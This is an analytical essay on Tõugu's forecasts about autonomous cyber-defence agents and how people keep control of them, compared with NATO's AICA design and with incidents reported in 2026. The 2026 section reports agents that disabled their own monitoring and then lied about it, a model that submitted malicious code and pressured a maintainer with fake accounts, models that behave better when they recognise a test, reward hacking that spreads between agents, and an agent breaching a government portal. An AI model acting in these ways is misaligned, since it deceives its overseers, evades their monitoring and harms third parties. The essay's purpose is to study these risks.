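Tõugu's argument from volume is stronger now than in 2011. He was writing about network data, but the argument also applies to software fixes, because few organisations have enough staff to assess and test hundreds of them a month by hand. In 2008 an organisation could protect itself against Conficker with a patch and some sensible settings. Those measures still work, but large organisations may soon need AI to carry them out in time.

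### Tõugu's forecasts of AI

In 2011 Tõugu thought AGI was at least some decades away, and he treated general translation between languages as requiring it. He also mentioned the Singularity, a hypothetical point when machines become more intelligent than people and progress speeds up beyond human control. He told readers they need not believe in it, because defenders would need better AI than attackers either way.

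LLMs now translate ordinary text on almost any subject between the major languages, which makes it hard to see how both of Tõugu's views about AGI could be right. If LLMs count as AGI, it took about fifteen years to arrive, and if they don't, general translation didn't need AGI. Both views could still hold if general translation meant faultless translation of poetry or of languages with few written texts, but most users of translation have much lower standards.

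In 2012 he wrote that the idea of AGI assumed that unsupervised learning would lead to explosive growth in machine knowledge. He accepted that such learning was useful for finding patterns in data but saw no sign that it would yield a general understanding of the world in the foreseeable future.

LLMs get much of their knowledge in roughly this way, by first learning to predict the next word in a huge number of texts. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word is already in the text. Developers then train the model further using human judgements and tasks with checkable answers, so the method as a whole is not purely unsupervised. A single model can summarise a contract, write a program and look for flaws in it, which is far more than Tõugu expected from this kind of learning, though people still disagree about whether the result is understanding.

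Tõugu also expected cyber defence to rely on narrow AI for a long time. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its success at finding flaws to its ability to write code. Developers who want a model that programs well will therefore tend to get one that can also find flaws, even if they didn't intend it for security work.

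## Autonomous defensive agents and the danger of losing control of them

In 2011 Tõugu based his hopes for intelligent agents on DDoS attack simulations by Igor Kotenko and colleagues in St Petersburg. In these simulations, one team of agents floods a server with traffic and another team defends it. The defenders work from several places because a flood is easiest to detect near the server, where all the traffic arrives, but easiest to separate from legitimate traffic near the machines that send it.

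Kotenko's *Agent-based modelling and simulation of network cyber-attacks and cooperative defence mechanisms* (2010) describes a run on a small simulated network. For the first 300 seconds, only ordinary users contact the server. The attack then starts, and the defenders detect it within 50 seconds because the senders exceed the normal number of bits per second. They block the flood and destroy some of the attacking agents. At 600 seconds, the surviving attackers each raise their output from 0.5 to 0.83, which would make up for losing two-fifths of their team, and start faking their source addresses. The defenders' first method now fails. They notice that traffic has changed without triggering an alarm, so they switch to watching for a sudden increase in new addresses and detect the attack again by 700 seconds.

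The run shows that agents can change their methods without waiting for a person. It is weaker evidence of how well they would work on the internet, because the same researchers designed both sides and gave the defenders a method that worked against the second attack.

Destroying the attacking agents is also much easier in a simulation. In a real DDoS attack they run on hijacked computers, usually without the owners' knowledge, so a defender who destroys one is interfering with somebody else's machine. Tõugu thought that once legal and commercial problems were solved, it should be possible in principle to create a "cyber police" of mobile agents, programs that move from machine to machine. These agents would need an infrastructure that adversaries could not enter, and internet providers would have to cooperate.

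There was already a partial precedent in 2011, when the FBI and a non-profit internet organisation took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and sent the infected machines a command to shut the malware down. They needed a court order, and a judge could consider the plan in advance because it involved one known command. A judge would not have time to consider the actions of agents that choose for themselves what to do on thousands of machines.

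### The 2012 paper on command and control

Tõugu kept the cyber police in his 2012 paper but now asked how people would stay in control of such agents. He started from a familiar loop in control theory, in which orders lead to behaviour, behaviour has effects, and information about the new situation shapes the next orders. In a heating system that information is just a temperature, but for a program in an unfamiliar network, working out the situation can be a hard intellectual problem, and every later decision depends on the answer.

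An adversary can attack any part of the loop. Tõugu's example was an American RQ-170 drone that Iran reportedly captured in 2011, possibly by feeding it false position data.

The agents Tõugu had in mind would have beliefs, desires and intentions, a design that computer scientists took from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. Suppose an agent guards a hospital's network. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, for example that a server is sending records to an unknown address. Its desires are the situations it should bring about, such as no records leaving without permission. It compares the two to find possible goals, such as blocking the address or disconnecting the server. The goal it commits to is its intention, and it then takes a plan from a library or makes a new one. He warned that these terms come from human psychology and that agents need not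 behave as people do.

An agent also has to decide what to do first. It may have many priorities, which are laborious to set one by one. Tõugu proposed sorting them into a much smaller number of groups and using one function for each group to calculate its priorities from the agent's state. He compared these groups to emotions. When the hospital's agent detects an attack, one function might raise the priority of blocking traffic and cutting connections and lower that of routine requests. The agent can then react quickly, but a false alarm would change the priorities in the same way, a mistake Tõugu likened to a person's panic.

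Tõugu expected misread commands to be the most common threat but, in principle, the easiest to avoid. His remedy was to keep the command language as simple as possible. An order such as "disconnect server 12" leaves less room for error than "deal with the problem on the file server". It is harder to prevent agents from misreading situations, because designers cannot foresee every system that an agent will meet. Tõugu recommended testing agents carefully and letting them operate only on known platforms. He offered no comparable remedy for wrong priorities, noting only that it is hard to foresee all the combinations that can arise.

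Agents that work in teams pose further dangers. They negotiate with each other about how to reach the commander's general goals, so the commander has less control over each agent and can observe only part of their communication. They might also form unwanted coalitions. Tõugu suggested strict constraints on their behaviour, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to harm people. He also suggested emergency messages to all agents at once and a built-in way to destroy them. An agent could destroy itself if it lost contact and received no commands for some time.

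### Whether anyone could prove the agents safe

Tõugu thought it "practically impossible" to verify the safety of intelligent cyber weapons with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program cannot do certain things. The number of states quickly becomes too large to check. Ten agents with ten possible states each have 10 billion joint states, which a computer checking a million a second would get through in under three hours. Twenty such agents have 10²⁰ joint states, which would take the same computer about three million years. Real agents and the networks around them have far more than ten states each.

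However, a proof does not always have to check every state. Engineers can put a small program between the agent and the machine that refuses certain actions, such as deleting files outside one folder, and prove that this program works. The proof holds no matter how intelligent the agent is. Tõugu's belief that nobody could verify that agents would obey even strict constraints therefore seems too pessimistic for rules about which files and machines an agent may touch. His doubt is better justified for rules like Asimov's, since nobody knows how to write a complete definition of harm in code.

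Tõugu regarded Stuxnet as one of the most sophisticated examples of malware with the properties of an agent, and its makers tried to limit both its damage and its spread. It sabotaged equipment only where it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers. Its makers also limited how often it could copy itself from a USB drive and set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. It still reached many computers that were not its targets, in Iran and abroad. The limits on damage worked much better than the limits on spread, which is a discouraging precedent for a mobile cyber police.

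### The scenario for 2030 and 2045

The 2012 paper leads up to a scenario that Tõugu called "rather extreme" but possible in principle. By 2030, descendants of Stuxnet attack many kinds of industrial equipment, and botnets have become armies of fairly intelligent fighters. They do a lot of harm until defenders build teams of agents too. The defending agents have the advantage because they can communicate openly, while the attackers have to hide. To improve the defending agents further, their owners give them more autonomy, including the ability to set new goals. Most users find this convenient and pay less attention to security.

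By 2045 people have trouble controlling the agents, which start a conflict by themselves. Everyone can see which country the defending agents belong to, but the attacking agents seem to come from several countries and to have formed a coalition. It takes a lot of diplomacy to clear the matter up.

The first half of the story is more convincing because nobody makes an obviously foolish decision, and the owners hand over control a little at a time because the agents do their job well. The second half depends on agents that have desires of their own, and Tõugu did not explain how they would acquire desires that conflict with their owners'. But the story doesn't really need such desires. If the owners tell an agent to stop attacks at their source, and the source is a computer abroad, breaking into that computer may simply be a step in the agent's plan.

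Tõugu also thought the scenario did not require AGI. He saw less danger in the weapons' intelligence than in their ability and willingness to pursue their own goals.

Tõugu returned to the subject in *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (2013), where he analysed known cases of misbehaviour by cyber weapons. In the abstract he attributes the risk to misunderstood commands and misinterpreted situations, and does not mention emotions or coalitions. He concludes that designers should pay special attention to the weapons' situation awareness, meaning how well they interpret what is happening around them.

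### NATO's case for autonomous defenders

In June 2013 the NATO CCD COE devoted its annual conference to automation. In the foreword to the *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings*, Gabriel Jakobson and Rain Ottis wrote that defences had to become "smarter and more autonomous", and that reducing the human role would create new security challenges, many of them ethical and legal.

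A NATO research group, IST-152, later made a detailed case for autonomy. It began work in 2016, and its members included Mauno Pihelgas of the CCD COE. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's design for an agent that would protect the computers on a military vehicle, ship or drone.

They assume that enemy malware will sometimes get in whatever the defenders do. On a civilian network, sensors could send their data to a security operations centre. On a battlefield this may not be possible, because the enemy may be jamming the radio or the crew may have to keep silent to avoid detection. The crew are unlikely to have the skill or the time to fight malware themselves, and a drone has no crew. The agent therefore has to detect the malware, plan a response and carry it out alone.

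In one of their examples, infected maintenance equipment passes malware to the computer that steers a parked vehicle, and the malware starts to probe the vehicle's other systems. An agent on the steering computer detects the probing and alerts the other agents. When the malware changes a file in the system that handles battle information, the agent there finds that no maintenance is due and calls for diagnostics. The agent guarding the radio, already warned, rejects any changes that lack special authorisation. The agents isolate their systems, and the maintenance crew finds the malware. The example is invented, and in 2019 Kott and colleagues knew of no existing agent with the abilities they described.

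They allow an agent to delete or quarantine software only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. It may copy itself to another computer only in exceptional, well-specified conditions, and never outside the friendly network. A human or an automated command post should be able to watch, direct and change what it does whenever communications allow. It must also report data on request so its controllers can judge whether to trust it.

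Even with these limits, the agent might disable a friendly computer or destroy important data. Kott and colleagues accept that risk because, in combat, people may die if the agent does nothing about the malware. This argument is strong on a battlefield but much weaker in an office, where people can usually disconnect a machine and wait for help.

Two of their requirements make control harder. The agent has to hide from the malware, but hiding well and communicating covertly also make it harder for its own side to observe. It also has to learn, so after a few months in use it may no longer behave like the version its designers tested.

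### Where the two views differ

Tõugu and the NATO group both expected autonomous agents to become important in cyber defence, and both wanted strict constraints and a way for people to intervene. They disagree most sharply about lost contact. Tõugu suggested that an agent might destroy itself when it stops receiving commands, whereas Kott and colleagues want agents largely because they expect contact to fail.

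*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article about connected devices on the battlefield, describes a scenario in which an agent called Blue-17 detects malware and asks its command post what to do. When no answer comes, it asks two neighbouring agents, which don't reply either. It then isolates the malware on its own. If Blue-17 had followed Tõugu's suggestion, it might have destroyed itself just when the device needed it, and an enemy could have removed every defending agent by jamming the radio for long enough.

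The rest of the scenario supports Tõugu's caution. A late reply arrives from a neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over Blue-23 and overwrites it with a copy of itself. This is the right decision in the story. But if a fault had corrupted the signature, Blue-17 would have eliminated a healthy ally, and a fault that affected many signatures could make defenders across a whole network attack each other. Overwriting an agent on another device also seems to break the NATO group's rule that destructive actions stay on the agent's own computer.

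The article's own safeguard is that an agent destroys itself, or is removed, if it leaves its intended network. This addresses the danger of agents spreading while still letting them defend the network when the radio fails. The article also warns that an agent could learn from experience that asking its command post is generally useless.

The two views therefore differ mainly over how much autonomy an agent should keep when nobody can reach it. Neither side spells out a middle course, in which an agent without contact could continue with actions that people can easily undo, such as quarantining a file, but would wait for approval before deleting anything or acting on other machines. This would make the agent somewhat less effective against fast malware, but a mistaken quarantine is much easier to repair than a mistaken deletion.

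### Evidence from 2026

Many of today's agents are general-purpose LLMs that can use ordinary software. Nobody built them as cyber weapons, so they are only a rough test of Tõugu's warnings. But they plan, act on their own initiative and communicate with each other, the abilities that worried him.

The closest match is with the danger of misread commands. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Tõugu's remedy, a simple command language, would be hard to apply here, because much of the appeal of these agents is that they take instructions in everyday English.

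A misunderstanding explains the false denial less well. Tõugu worried about adversaries feeding false information to an agent, but here the agent gave false information to the people supervising it, so they could not rely on its account to find the mistake.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines whether the model mistook a real person for part of the exercise. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

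This looks more like the wrong priorities Tõugu described than a misread situation. It also weakens the main recommendation of his 2013 paper, because in this case better information about the situation did not make the model behave better. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

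Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If they behave better because they recognise a test, their behaviour may have improved less in real use than in the replays. This possibility is a problem for Tõugu's approach, which relied on careful testing because he thought proof was not feasible.

The nearest evidence on unwanted coalitions comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), in which Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the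 others.

The agents in Vaid's experiments imitated one another, which did not require them to form a coalition, agree on a common aim or work against anyone. Vaid also studied cheating on tasks, not attacks on computers. But the experiments support Tõugu's more general point that people cannot predict what a team will do by checking its members one at a time. They also suggest that bad behaviour can spread through a team even if its agents lack the desires and near-emotions in Tõugu's scenario.

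We can learn less from 2026 about losing contact with agents, because a company that runs agents on its own computers can usually switch them off. A commander may be unable to do that with an agent on a distant drone.

Nothing has happened on the scale of the conflict that Tõugu imagined for 2045. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The case most like his scenario came in June, when an agent from the American company breached a foreign government's system, a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody told the Australian government until September, about three months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the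 incident "completely unacceptable".
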